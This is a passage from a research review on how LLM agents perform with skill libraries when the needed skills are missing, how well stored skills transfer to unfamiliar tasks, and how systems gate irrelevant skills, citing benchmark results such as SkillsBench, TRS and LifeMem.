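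Even the largest model did worse with success-only skills when a request left out a detail the tool needed. Its accuracy fell from 44.5 to 40.0 percent, whereas with warnings it was 44.0 percent. The drop to 40.0 amounts to nine tasks out of 200 and could be chance, but it is what one would expect if the model copied a procedure without checking that it had everything the procedure required. Lin and colleagues had switched off the models' extended reasoning, which might have prevented some of these errors.

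Extended reasoning does not fully protect a model, however. In DeR2, most of the models that lost accuracy were reasoning models. A model's accuracy without documents also did not reliably predict whether the papers would hurt its performance. Of the two best models on the question alone, GPT-5.2 gained 5.3 points from the full set of papers and Gemini 3 Pro lost 10.5. Doubao 1.8, which was much weaker without documents, lost only 0.3.

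The harms that remain for a strong solver may also be harder for it to avoid. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had not opened any skill in 9 of its 13 harms on the Treasury questions. Tank and Nama attribute these to the skills' names and short descriptions, which stay in the prompt throughout a task. Choosing well which skills to open cannot prevent this influence, but filtering the library before the solver sees it might. In *SkillsVote* (2026), such a filter raised the average gain from 3.3 to 6.0 points and reduced the average loss from 6.7 to 6.0 points.

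## What happens to accuracy when the needed skills are removed

Most of the experiments described so far left a suitable skill available to the solver or mixed covered and uncovered tasks. A more direct test of a coverage gap removes the suitable skills from the library while keeping the problems and the solver fixed, so any fall in accuracy is due to the gap.

### Tasks that come with their own skills

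Testing how accuracy changes when skills are removed requires tasks whose suitable skills are known in advance. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 87 such tasks from eight domains, including natural science, finance and software engineering. Each task has written instructions, a sealed computing environment with the data, one or more curated skills and an automatic check of the result. Most would take a human specialist one to four hours.

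The skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9 to 50.5 percent across 18 combinations of model and agent software, and every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 points. Natural science gained most, at 28.8 points, and mathematics and operations research least, at 9.7. On a subset of 30 tasks with five runs each, Xu and Wu (2026), in *Skill Availability and Presentation Granularity in Large-Language-Model Agents*, found gains of 27 to 36 points for GPT-5.5 and 18 to 26 for DeepSeek V4 Flash, depending on how they presented the skills. Even strong models can therefore have much lower pass rates when a skill is missing.

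These gains are probably larger than they would be on ordinary work, because Li, Liu and colleagues rejected candidate tasks on which the skills made no measurable difference. They also tried to keep the skills from revealing solutions. Each skill had to apply to a whole class of problems, and an automatic check rejected any skill that contained a task's file names, special numbers or expected output.

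Liu, Ji and colleagues object in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* that many of the skills still amount to a solution guide. In one task, the agent must find the days on which certain river stations flooded. The task's three skills contain instructions for downloading the water levels, the address of the file with the flood thresholds, and code for counting flood days. They leave the agent little to work out, even though they don't include the answer. Removing such skills takes away more help than removing a typical entry from a general library would.

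An agent without a suitable skill could also try to write one. When Li, Liu and colleagues had three agents write their own skills before each task, all three scored 8 to 12 points below their no-skill baselines. Sometimes the agents never opened the skills they had written, left themselves too little effort for the task after writing them, or followed advice in them that was wrong but stated confidently.

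### Searching 34,198 skills with and without the right ones

Liu, Ji and colleagues used 84 of these tasks for the largest removal experiment so far. They gathered 34,198 skills from open-source repositories and tested three models, each in its own agent software, with three runs per task.

The first test measured how well an agent could find the curated skills after they were added to the collection. The table shows the share of a task's curated skills that appeared among the top results, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the agent.

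| Search method | Top 3 | Top 5 | Top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One embedding search with the task description | 38.1% | 47.0% | 52.3% |
| Agent writes its own queries, keywords only | 24.1% | 26.6% | 27.5% |
| Agent writes its own queries, embeddings only | 56.8% | 63.1% | 66.5% |
| Agent combines both, using names and descriptions | 57.7% | 63.5% | 66.7% |
| Agent combines both, using the full text as well | 57.3% | 65.5% | 68.3% |

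An agent that can inspect results and rephrase its query finds considerably more skills than a single search does, but even the best method left about a third of the curated skills out of the top five results.

Liu, Ji and colleagues then compared pass rates, using the last search method in the table.

| What the agent has | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curated skills, with an instruction to load them all | 55.4% | 38.5% | 41.2% |
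| Curated skills, loaded only if the agent chooses | 51.2% | 38.9% | 31.6% |
| Five search results, curated skills in the collection | 40.1% | 33.5% | 26.7% |
| Five search results, curated skills removed | 38.4% | 19.8% | 19.7% |
| No skills | 35.4% | 21.8% | 20.5% |

In a sixth condition, the agent had the curated skills along with similar ones from the collection, usually five in all. Claude's pass rate fell to 43.5 percent, although it still had every skill it needed. *SkillCoach* (2026) likewise reports that most agents did worse when five unsuitable skills were added to the suitable ones.

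When the curated skills were removed from the collection, accuracy fell by 13.7 points for Kimi, 7.0 for Qwen and only 1.7 for Claude. Claude had little benefit left to lose, because it had already dropped 15 points when it had to search for skills itself, which left it just 4.7 points above its no-skill baseline. Its small drop therefore doesn't show that it copes best with a missing skill.

### How much the small gaps can show

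After the removal, Claude scored 3.0 points above its baseline, Kimi 2.0 below and Qwen 0.8 below. Each score rests on 252 runs, so these gaps amount to about eight more successes for Claude, five fewer for Kimi and two fewer for Qwen. If the runs were independent, chance would typically move the difference between two such scores by about four points. Comparing the same tasks in both conditions makes the estimate somewhat more precise, but none of the gaps is good evidence of a gain or a loss.

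Liu, Ji and colleagues conclude that stronger models are better at ignoring irrelevant skills and that such skills are more likely to hurt weaker models. That may be true, but losses of five runs for one model and two for another are too small to establish it. Kimi's 13.7-point drop, about 35 runs, is far too large to be due to chance. The experiment therefore gives strong evidence that a library can lose all its benefit when a needed skill is missing, and weak evidence that it can then do harm.

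How often each agent loaded a skill helps explain why the scores ended up so close to the baselines.

| Runs in which the agent loaded any skill | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curated skills at hand | 62.2% | 86.1% | 73.8% |
| Search, curated skills in the collection | 44.4% | 69.7% | 65.5% |
| Search, curated skills removed | 16.3% | 37.7% | 54.8% |

With the curated skills gone, Claude loaded no skill in about five of every six runs, so one would expect it to score near its baseline. Its tendency not to load skills limited its use of ones that didn't fit the problem. The same tendency hurt when the right skills were available, because Claude loaded all of them in only 49 percent of runs.

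In the earlier formula, the change in accuracy on uncovered problems is −q·h, where q is the chance of using an unsuitable skill and h is the harm it does. Kimi's loss of 2.0 points with q = 0.377 implies that h is about 5 points, and Qwen's loss of 0.8 points with q = 0.548 implies about 1.5. The true value of h could easily be zero for both models. Qwen loaded skills more often than Kimi but lost less accuracy, so the loading rate alone does not predict the size of the loss.

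The remaining skills also still partly covered the tasks. GPT-5.4 rated how well the search results covered each task on a scale from 1 to 5, where a 3 means that the skills cover some key aspects of the task but miss significant parts. The average for Claude's results fell only from 4.01 to 3.49, and the other two agents' averages fell by about as much. The agents were therefore like a solver who has tiling cards for the chessboard problem. The skills covered less in Sha and colleagues' tests with made-up rules, where every score stayed at zero even with retrieved skills.

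### Rewriting the skills that remain

If the library has only loosely related skills, the agent might adapt them. Liu, Ji and colleagues had each agent read the task and the retrieved skills, attempt the task, and judge its own result without access to the official check. The agent then wrote a new set of skills, which could combine parts of several retrieved ones, and restarted the task with that set.

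| Search results | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curated skills in the collection, results unchanged | 40.1% | 33.5% | 26.7% |
| Curated skills in the collection, results rewritten | 48.2% | 26.7% | 30.8% |
| Curated skills removed, results unchanged | 38.4% | 19.8% | 19.7% |
| Curated skills removed, results rewritten | 37.9% | 23.1% | 21.5% |

Rewriting the skills raised Claude's accuracy by 8.1 points when the collection included the curated skills, but did not raise it when they were missing. Without the curated skills, rewriting increased the share of runs in which Claude loaded a skill from 16 to 61 percent, but Claude solved no more tasks, evidently because the rewritten skills looked more relevant without being more useful.

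Liu, Ji and colleagues describe rewriting as a multiplier of what the retrieved skills already contain, rather than a source of new knowledge. Claude's results fit this description well, but the other models' results fit it less well. Rewriting lowered Kimi's score by 6.8 points when the curated skills were in the collection. After those skills were removed, Qwen's largest gain, from 19.7 to 24.6 percent, came from a cheaper method that improves each skill separately, without seeing the task.

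On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks with no curated skills, rewriting helped all three models. Claude passed 57.7 percent without skills, 61.4 percent with search results and 65.5 percent with rewritten search results. GPT-5.4 rated the coverage of these search results at about 4, so a general collection seems to serve these tasks better than the specialised tasks in SkillsBench. Part of the gain may also come from the practice attempt, but no condition tested this by letting an agent attempt the task and then start again without skills.

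Yang, Zhang and colleagues (*SkillSeek*, 2026) repeated part of this work with Qwen3.5-397B but left the curated skills in the collection. Their scores give partial credit, so only the differences are comparable. Search results raised the score from 35.2 to 41.7 percent, and rewriting raised it to 44.2. But in a small pool of 192 curated skills, rewriting lowered the score from 47.0 to 39.7. Each figure comes from one run per task, and Yang and colleagues treat differences below two points as noise.

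They also compared tasks for which the top five search results included a curated skill with tasks for which they did not. The average score for the first group was between 2.5 points lower and 14.9 points higher, depending on the model that ranked the results. This comparison is weaker evidence about the effect of a coverage gap than removing skills is, because the two groups contain different tasks. Skills may be easy to find for tasks that are also unusually easy or hard.

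### Substitutes from a marketplace

*An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) is the closest repeat of the removal with newer models. It used the 23 SkillsBench tasks that have a single curated skill. For each task, it searched 37,596 public skills for substitutes, excluding copies of the curated skill. It then gave the agent one of the five most relevant substitutes at a time, with an explicit instruction to use it.

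| Skill supplied | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2% | 29.0% | 17.4% |
| The task's curated skill | 49.3% | 44.9% | 18.8% |
| The most relevant substitute | 42.0% | 40.6% | 14.5% |
| Average over all five substitutes | 40.3% | 39.1% | 16.5% |
| The substitute that best supports the task's steps | 46.4% | 44.9% | 20.3% |

On average, the substitutes preserved about a third of GPT-5.5's gain from the curated skill and nearly two thirds of DeepSeek's. Qwen had succeeded on only one more run with the curated skill, so there was almost no gain to preserve. Its drop with the most relevant substitute was two runs out of 69. These results give little support to the idea that a substitute harms weak models, but they show that a public collection can partly make up for a missing skill.

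The last row ranks the same five substitutes differently. A language model lists the operations that a task requires and checks how far each skill supports them. Full support for an operation counts 1, partial support 0.5, no support 0 and a conflict with the task −1, and a skill's score is the average. For a task on cleaning laboratory data, the most relevant substitute was a converter for medical units. But the converter only works if the unit of each value is known, and identifying the units was part of the task. Under the new ranking, a skill for cleaning clinical data scored higher. It also covered incomplete records and implausible values.

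The new ranking gained three runs each for GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek and four for Qwen. Cheng and colleagues devised it after noticing that the relevance ranking often missed better candidates on these same tasks, so it still needs to be tested on new ones. It also depends on the task's wording to indicate the required steps, and the chessboard problem's wording doesn't indicate them, unlike a request to clean data.

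*SkillBuffBench* (2026), from November, is designed to compare how current proprietary and open models perform with no skill, a curated skill, or free choice from an installed library. So far, only the design and a first set of tasks have been published.

### One library, two groups of tasks

Another approach is to keep the library unchanged and separate the tasks it covers from those it does not. In *EconSkills*, Quan and Liu (2026) built 50 skills for looking up economic figures on official websites and ran GPT-5-mini once on each of 360 tasks. The library had a skill from the same family (the same procedure with a different date, country or data series) for 150 of the tasks and none for the other 210.

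| Added to the prompt | Matching skill exists | No matching skill |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 44.0% | 16.7% |
| Five retrieved skills | 48.0% | 14.3% |
| One skill, described as optional | 46.0% | 11.4% |
| Five random skills | 41.3% | 12.4% |
| All 50 skills | 18.0% | 6.7% |

With five retrieved skills, the agent solved 102 of the 360 tasks, compared with 101 without skills. It solved six more of the tasks the skill library covered and five fewer of those it didn't. Both changes are small enough to be due to chance, but the overall average would not show them even if they were real.

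Success on uncovered tasks fell most clearly when the agent was given a single optional skill, with 24 successes instead of 35. A difference this large would arise by chance about 4 percent of the time, and Quan and Liu made several such comparisons, so the evidence is only moderate. The prompt had told the agent that the skill might not match and could be ignored. In some runs, the agent stopped making progress but stayed on the wrong page because of a loosely related skill.

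Of the 150 tasks in the covered group, 50 are the ones from which Quan and Liu made the skills. The optional skill raised successes on those 50 from 21 to 24, but on the 100 new variants the agent solved 45 tasks with or without it. In a separate test that ran each variant three times and did not describe the skill as optional, the matching skill raised success from 41.0 to 49.3 percent. Skills can therefore carry over to new variants, but a test that includes the source tasks may exaggerate how much they help.

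### Cards made from the test problems

In mathematics, this effect may be much larger. *Scaffolding, Not Stronger Reasoning* (ICML 2026) examines published TRS cards made from DeepMath problems. Each solver attempts the same problems with and without retrieved cards. Retrieval raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy by 10.4 points and GPT-5.4's by 4.2. GPT-5.5 gained 0.6 points, too little to be reliable.

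The library included exact source cards, which a model had written from the test problems themselves. When the experimenters removed these cards, the gains did not persist, and GPT-5.5 scored 2.6 points lower than when it worked directly.

The search in TRS makes this issue likely because Zhao and colleagues index cards by source problem, so a problem already in the index matches itself almost perfectly. If the chessboard puzzle had been a source problem, a search for it would return the colouring card first.

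A source card can give an unfair advantage even if it doesn't contain the answer. In an audit of another set of mathematics cards, *Distill Skills into Weights, Not Prompts* (2026) reports an answer-recovery rate of 2.4 percent from the question alone, 5.1 percent with the matching card and 94.2 percent with the full solution. Such a card rarely reveals the answer, but it identifies a method that worked on exactly this problem. If the hard part of the problem is finding the method, the card may remove most of the difficulty.

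Zhao and colleagues' experiment kept source and test problems separate, and GPT-4o-mini gained only 1.8 points on mathematics. This small gain is consistent with the removal study if most of the 10.4-point gain came from source cards, although differences in problems or prompts could also contribute. The removal study therefore gives less reason to doubt their results than to doubt tests that reuse published cards without checking which problems the cards came from.

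Removing a source card does not always create a coverage gap. In a library of this kind, a common strategy has many cards, so another should take the missing card's place. However, the gains did not persist, which suggests that even these similar cards gave little help. For a rare strategy, the source card may have been the only one, in which case removing it does leave a gap. The overall result combines both cases.

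How easily chance could explain the 2.6-point loss depends on how many individual results changed. On 500 problems, for example, the loss would be a net 13 correct answers. If 20 answers went from right to wrong and 7 from wrong to right, chance would produce a split at least that uneven only about 2 percent of the time. If 60 went from right to wrong and 47 from wrong to right, it would do so about a quarter of the time.

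Other results in the study also point towards harm for GPT-5.5. When it received random cards or cards from further down the ranking, the balance between rescues and harms moved towards harms. A manual audit traced many failures to cards that were partly applicable and introduced one of four kinds of error:

- needless caveats
- a change of convention, such as treating rotated tilings as identical when the problem counts them separately
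- the wrong limiting case, such as a formula for very large boards applied to a small one
- symbols whose meaning drifted during the solution

The tiling and board examples are invented, but all four errors occur only when a card is similar enough to the problem for the solver to treat it as relevant.

### Why the strongest solver fared differently

In *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, the strongest model, Claude, was the only one to stay above its baseline after the skills were removed. In *Scaffolding, Not Stronger Reasoning*, the strongest solver fell below its baseline. These results conflict less than they seem to, because Claude's lead of eight runs does not show that it was safe from the removal. The first study also removed expert skills for specialised computer tasks, while the second removed short cards drawn from the test problems themselves.

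The solvers also differed in how easily they could avoid a bad skill. Claude saw the skills' names and descriptions and usually loaded none of them. TRS puts the text of the card into the prompt, so a solver has to read the advice even if it then disregards it.

In mathematics, a strong solver also has more correct answers that a misleading card could spoil. Zhao and colleagues' three stronger solvers would have solved many of the problems without a card, and they had few failures that a card could fix. On SkillsBench, Claude failed nearly two thirds of its runs without skills, so a loosely related skill could fix many failures and had fewer successes to spoil.

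GPT-5.5 still averaged about four points above its baseline when Cheng and colleagues told it to use the substitute skills, but it scored 2.6 points below its baseline with the mathematics cards. Both differences are modest, but they suggest that the kind of task matters at least as much as the strength of the solver. A public skill for cleaning clinical data can supply thresholds and procedures that GPT-5.5 would otherwise have to work out, whereas a card from a neighbouring mathematics problem seldom contains information the model lacks.

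## How far stored skills carry over to unfamiliar domains

A fixed library also develops coverage gaps when the problems change, as happens whenever people give a system tasks its builders did not plan for. The drop in performance should depend on how much the new problems differ from the source corpus. They may be new tasks from the same collection, tasks from another collection in the same subject, tasks in a different format, or tasks in an environment or subject that the library does not cover.

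### Fresh tasks from the same collection

Skills can fail to carry over even between tasks in one environment. In *Break It Down, Pass It On* (Feng, Bijoy and colleagues, 2026), agents worked through a benchmark task by task and wrote skills as they went. One agent wrote a single skill for each task, while another split each task into subtasks and wrote a skill for each subtask. The skills were either text notes or Python functions, and the retriever returned five at a time. Splitting a task may help by itself, so each agent is compared with its own no-skill baseline. The table gives average success for 11 models on app use, office work and data science.

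| Each skill covers | No skills | Text skills | Code skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| A whole task | 22.1% | 20.9% | 18.0% |
| One subtask | 24.8% | 26.7% | 25.3% |

Whole-task skills lowered average success and subtask skills raised it slightly, but some models changed much more than the average. On AppWorld, Gemini-3.1-Pro fell from 68.1 to 58.0 percent with whole-task notes and rose from 68.3 to 72.4 percent with subtask notes. GPT-OSS-120B fell from 27.3 to 1.0 percent with whole-task functions. The whole-task agent did better on every benchmark when Feng and colleagues gave it the other agent's subtask skills instead of its own, so the difference lies at least partly in the skills. Two tasks may share only a login and a search through a long list, in which case a skill for one whole task includes steps the other doesn't need.

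They also propose a score for how useful a skill will be. Its specificity is the chance that the skill is at least as similar to its closest task as two random tasks are to each other. Its abstractness is

exp(H)/N

where N is the number of tasks and H measures how evenly the skill's similarity spreads over them (the entropy of the similarities, after a softmax with temperature 0.1). A skill equally similar to every task has an abstractness of 1. Utility is the product of specificity and abstractness. For the subtask agent, success rose from 22.8 percent on the tasks with the lowest-scoring retrieved skills to 31.0 percent on those with the highest. When Feng and colleagues split the library at the median score and reran the tasks with one half at a time, the high-scoring half did better.

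The score undervalues rare strategies, though. Suppose a skill has a similarity of 0.8 to one task in 1,000 and 0.1 to all the others. Its abstractness is about 0.05, so its utility is at most about 0.05, even if no other skill solves that one task. Someone who used the score to prune a library would delete the colouring card early.

How well skills carry over probably also depends on how much the tasks in a collection overlap. *Memento-Skills* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared two collections, with Gemini-3.1-Flash as the solver. Humanity's Last Exam contains expert-written questions in eight academic subjects, and GAIA contains varied questions that require browsing and other tools. The system starts with five basic skills, such as web search. After a wrong answer, it rewrites the skill it identifies as the cause or creates a new one.

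| | Humanity's Last Exam | GAIA |
|---|---|---|
| Training and test questions | 788 and 342 | 100 and 65 |
| Skills after training | 235 | 41 |
| Training accuracy, first round | 30.8% | 65.1% |
| Test accuracy, skill improvement off | 17.9% | 52.3% |
| Test accuracy, full system | 38.7% | 66.0% |

Zhou and colleagues attribute the larger gain on Humanity's Last Exam to the subjects its questions share. The system often reused a skill from one biology question on another, whereas most of the skills it improved during GAIA training were never used in the test. This explanation is plausible, but the exam also had nearly eight times as many training questions, so its skill library would have covered more even without shared subjects.

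The size of both gains is uncertain because the comparison system still retrieves skills and only stops improving them, so it is not a no-skill baseline. On GAIA the gain is about nine questions out of 65, which could be chance, and it is hard to say what else produced it if most of the new skills went unused. The system also scored hardly better on GAIA's test questions with the finished library than it had in its first round of training. By the same rough comparison, the gain on Humanity's Last Exam is about 8 points rather than 21.

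### Another collection in the same subject

Zhao and colleagues tested TRS on mathematics questions from outside the library's source. The library's 7,616 cards came from a contest archive with problems from the AIME, other American school contests and olympiads. The 120 test questions came from recent AIME papers and from HMMT, a tournament run by Harvard and MIT students. In this test, the search also covered the advice on the cards, and the system injected only the best match's advice. Five solvers attempted each question 32 times without a card and 8 times with one.

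Accuracy rose in 13 of the 25 pairs of solver and contest, about what chance would give. Average changes ranged from −1.11 points for Doubao 2.0 Pro to +1.88 for Doubao 1.8. The unequal number of attempts doesn't favour either condition, but it makes the scores with cards less precise. Zhao and colleagues treat the comparison as descriptive rather than as a significance test.

| Contest | Questions | Change in accuracy, points | Change in cost |
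|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 I | 15 | +2.54 | −10.8% |
| AIME 2024 II | 15 | +0.12 | −6.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | −0.56 | +4.9% |
| AIME 2026 | 30 | −0.04 | +7.3% |
| HMMT November 2025 | 30 | −0.48 | +7.1% |

Accuracy rose by an average of 0.3 points across the five contests, but that figure gives the 15 questions of AIME 2024 I as much weight as the 30 of a later contest. If every question counts equally, the average gain is 0.06 points. Cost fell in 20 of the 25 pairs, yet the average cost rose on the three newest contests, so a few large increases must have outweighed many smaller savings. The library had no measurable effect on accuracy, although it was built for the same kind of problem.

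*MemSkill* (Zhang, Long and colleagues, 2026) reports a more successful transfer with a different kind of skill. Its skills are instructions for taking notes on a long text, such as recording when an event happened and how long it lasted. The system learned them on LoCoMo, a set of very long conversations with questions about their content, and applied them to LongMemEval, another set of this type. When the systems ran on Llama 3.3 70B, a grading model gave MemSkill 60.9 points and the best rival memory system 56.4. When they ran on a Qwen model, the scores were 60.4 and 46.2. However, MemSkill on Qwen scored lower than a rival on word overlap with the reference answers, 25.3 to 29.2.

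LongMemEval was not completely new to the system, because Zhang and colleagues used part of it to tune their settings. On LongMemEval, they also compared MemSkill only with other memory systems, not with a version of MemSkill without the learned skills. On LoCoMo, where they did make that comparison, MemSkill scored 53.8 with learned skills and 46.5 with only its four starting operations (insert, update, delete and skip). It is unknown how much of that 7-point difference would remain on LongMemEval.

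### New formats and new environments

The same note-taking skills also worked on documents. Zhang and colleagues took questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from more than one Wikipedia article, and placed 50, 100 or 200 documents before each question. MemSkill outscored two rival systems at every length, by the widest margin with 200 documents. The comparison again lacked a version of MemSkill without learned skills, so it shows that the skills remained usable but not how much they improved the scores.

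*LifeMem* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a no-skill baseline. Its skill library comes from ten environments, including household tasks, shopping, web search and databases. LifeMem groups records of past tasks by their sequence of steps and distils each group into a few general rules, which are its skills. For a new task, the prompt contains these rules and some complete records.

The tests used two kinds of task that the library had not covered. In FEVER, an agent searches Wikipedia and decides whether a claim is supported, refuted or impossible to settle. The library already held HotpotQA tasks with the same search tool, so only the type of question was new. In the airline tasks of τ-bench, an agent helps simulated customers change bookings or claim refunds. The library had already covered τ-bench's online shop tasks.

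| System | FEVER, GPT-4o-mini | FEVER, DeepSeek-V3.2 | Airline, GPT-4o-mini | Airline, DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 40% | 39% | 32% | 38% |
| Synapse (retrieves records) | 38% | 43% | 26% | 40% |
| ExpeL (records and insights) | 41% | 32% | 26% | 42% |
| AutoSkill (skills) | 49% | 36% | 34% | 36% |
| LifeMem | 49% | 46% | 38% | 44% |
| LifeMem, rules only | 47% | 43% | 38% | 42% |

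LifeMem beat the baseline in all four comparisons, but the samples were small: 100 FEVER claims and 50 airline tasks. Across 300 attempts, it had 22 more successes than the baseline, and chance alone would typically shift that difference by about 12. The rival systems did worse than the baseline in six of their twelve results. In one failure that Qiu and colleagues examined, Synapse retrieved records from APIBank, a set of tool-use tasks, and the agent copied actions that don't exist in FEVER.

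The LifeMem paper attributes AutoSkill's weakness on FEVER to its failure to match any suitable skill. That explanation fits AutoSkill's score of 36 percent with DeepSeek but not its 49 percent with GPT-4o-mini, which equals LifeMem's score. LifeMem took its FEVER records only from HotpotQA, the one environment in the library with the same search tool, so that match did not depend on similarity alone. A system in a truly unfamiliar environment would lack this advantage.

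Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *GENMEM*, tested whether lessons from a mixed library help with web search, research reports, SQL database queries and programming. In GenMem, a trained model reads the problem and generates a four-part code, which is the address of a stored lesson, instead of ranking skills by similarity. The solver, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, ran in three agent programs, each with and without the lessons.

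| Tasks | Scores without skills | Changes in the three programs, points |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 56% to 58% | 0, −1, +1 |
| Research reports | 49% to 51% | +2.1, +2.0, +2.1 |
| SQL | 78% to 80% | +5, +1, +2 |
| Programming | 62% to 74% | +1, +1, +2 |

Ten of the twelve results improved and only one got worse, so a small real benefit is likely. The evidence is weaker than ten independent gains would be, because the same model attempted the same tasks in all three programs. The benefit was no smaller for SQL and programming than for web search. However, GenMem's set of addresses is fixed once the library exists, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that new domains may need finer distinctions than it can express.

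The largest jump is from DeepMath cards to short classification tasks. Zhao and colleagues tested two solvers on classifying sentiment, judging whether a sentence is grammatical, judging whether two sentences mean the same, and identifying the topic of a news item. Doubao's average accuracy fell by 1.0 point and GPT-OSS-120B's rose by 1.75. The scores move in half-point steps, which suggests 200 examples per task, few enough that both changes could be chance. A calculus card doesn't help a solver judge whether a sentence is grammatical, so any real gain must have come from the changed prompt. Costs rose by 76 percent for Doubao and 59 percent for GPT-OSS-120B. Plainly irrelevant cards raised costs but did little damage to accuracy, whereas the related cards in *Scaffolding, Not Stronger Reasoning* introduced mathematical errors.

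### Working habits or particular methods

A skill can contain general working habits, such as checking a result before submitting it, or a method for one kind of problem. LifeMem's results suggest that the general habits carry over better. In environments that the library covered, GPT-4o-mini completed 28.8 percent of tasks without memory, 37.6 percent with the rules alone and 42.8 percent with the records alone, so concrete records of what to do helped more than rules. On the new tasks (FEVER and the airline tasks), the rules alone accounted for 16 of the 22 additional successes. The rules are deliberately broad because LifeMem prompts for insights that apply to different tasks. This evidence is weak because the samples are small and no condition tested the records without the rules on the new tasks.

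More general skills aren't always better, however. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, success rose as skills became more abstract, then fell. The most helpful skills were routines for one step of a task, which can help with many tasks in the same environment but may not help outside it.

The skills in MemSkill are also less general than their success on documents might suggest. The skills it learned from conversations record times, places and participants, while those it learned from household tasks record where objects are and what limits an action. Questions about Wikipedia articles also depend on when something happened and who was involved, so the conversation skills suited them well. Zhang and colleagues did not test the conversation skills on household tasks.

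If habits carry over and methods don't, transfer will help little on a problem whose strategy is missing from the library. In the chessboard problem, a general reminder to reread the question might keep a solver from using the recurrence, but the solver would still have to think of the colours itself. The contest results are consistent with this, since TRS cards consist mostly of specific methods and brought no measurable gain on new contests. Another possible reason for the lack of gain is that the solvers already knew those methods.

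### How unfamiliar the new tasks were

Most of these tests share something important with the library's source.

| New tasks | Source of the skills | What they have in common |
|---|---|---|
| AIME and HMMT questions | Contest archive | Subject and style, and for the AIME the contest itself |
| LongMemEval | LoCoMo | Questions about long conversations |
| HotpotQA documents | LoCoMo | Finding facts in a long text |
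| FEVER | Ten environments, including HotpotQA | Wikipedia and its search tool |
| Airline tasks | Ten environments, including an online shop | Customer requests, company rules and tool calls |
| Text classification | DeepMath | Almost nothing |

A new dataset is therefore not necessarily out-of-distribution for the library, even if it is described as "held-out". In GenMem's question-answering experiments, Jiang and colleagues kept four datasets out of the solver's training but used them as sources for the library. A table in *LifeMem* probably mislabels the τ-bench training tasks as airline tasks, since it gives 115 test tasks, which is the size of τ-bench's retail set. If the label were correct, the airline test would be a familiar one.

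Stored skills do not always help in familiar environments either. On MiniWoB++, a set of simple web pages that the library covered, DeepSeek-V3.2 completed 94 percent of 48 tasks without memory and 65 percent with LifeMem. This loss of 14 tasks was larger than any loss on FEVER or the airline tasks. The three rival systems did no better than LifeMem on MiniWoB++.

LifeMem comes closest to testing one skill library at several distances from the environments it covers. GPT-4o-mini's gains fell from an average of 15.3 points in the covered environments to 9 on FEVER and 6 on the airline tasks. DeepSeek-V3.2's gains stayed nearly level, at 6.9, 7 and 6 points respectively. The tasks differ in difficulty, so neither model's results isolate the effect of distance.

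Some kinds of transfer have barely been tested. None of these studies moves a library from one demanding subject to another, such as from mathematics to physics. The classification test changed the subject but also replaced hard problems with easy ones, and GenMem's SQL and programming tests used a library with many sources. Zhou and colleagues had libraries from both GAIA and Humanity's Last Exam but did not swap them. Tests of the chessboard type of gap, where the subject is familiar but a strategy is missing, are just as scarce. Some AIME questions may well have needed a strategy that the archive lacked, but Zhao and colleagues did not label the questions by strategy, so those questions cannot be separated from the rest in the averages.

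## Recognising that no skill fits and solving the problem without one

In principle, a coverage gap should leave a solver no worse off than if it had no library. If no skill matches a problem, the solver can work on it without one.

This is true only if the system injects nothing when no skill fits, which rules out a retriever that always returns its top k skills. The solver must also have a way to act without skills.

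Even then, a solver without a skill may do badly. *Knowledge Activation* (Bakal, 2026) describes a framework that stores a company's internal procedures as skills for software agents. Without that knowledge, an agent guesses at the company's conventions, the user corrects it, and it runs into the next rule it does not know, while the failed attempts fill up its prompt. At Yahoo, 67 engineers who worked with a library of 87 such skills reported saving an average of 2.6 hours a week, but that average does not separate out the tasks that no skill covered. Added text can also make an agent perform worse. *Knowledge Activation* cites a study in which instruction files for code repositories lowered agents' success rates and raised costs by more than 20 percent.

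### Telling the solver to ignore bad advice

The simplest gate is a sentence in the prompt, such as the instruction in TRS to ignore irrelevant advice. The solver then has to judge whether the card fits the problem before it has found a method of its own. For the damaged chessboard, it could notice that the tiling card is meant for counting problems. But if it has not yet thought of colouring, it has no other method to compare with the card's recurrence.

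Telling a solver that a skill is optional still leaves the skill's text in the prompt, and even irrelevant text can lower the solver's score, as Sha and colleagues found with Claude Haiku 4.5. Quan and Liu's web agent did worse on tasks the skill library did not cover, even though its prompt described the skill as optional.

### A minimum similarity score

A second kind of gate rejects any skill whose similarity score is too low. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reflect, Revise, Reuse*, use one in EvoSkill-GUI, a system for agents that operate phone and computer apps through the screen. It compares the words of a request, Q, with the words of a skill's short description, T:

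score = 0.6 × |Q ∩ T|/|Q| + 0.4 × |Q ∩ T|/|Q ∪ T| + bonuses − penalty

|Q ∩ T| is the number of words they share, and |Q ∪ T| is the number of distinct words across both. A skill for the same app gets a bonus of 0.15, and matching keywords add at most 0.2. The penalty applies when the request contains distinctive words that the skill lacks. The agent reuses the highest-scoring skill if its score exceeds 0.6, and otherwise writes a new one.

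For the chessboard problem, the request might contain the words "domino", "cover", "board", "corner", "removed" and "possible", and the tiling card might contain "domino", "cover", "board", "count" and "ways". They share three words, so the score starts at 0.6 × 3/6 + 0.4 × 3/8, or 0.45. Full bonuses for matching subject and keywords would raise it to 0.80, well above the cutoff. A penalty of 0.3 because the card lacks "corner" and "removed" would lower it to 0.50. Whether the card is retrieved therefore depends on the size of the penalty for those two words.

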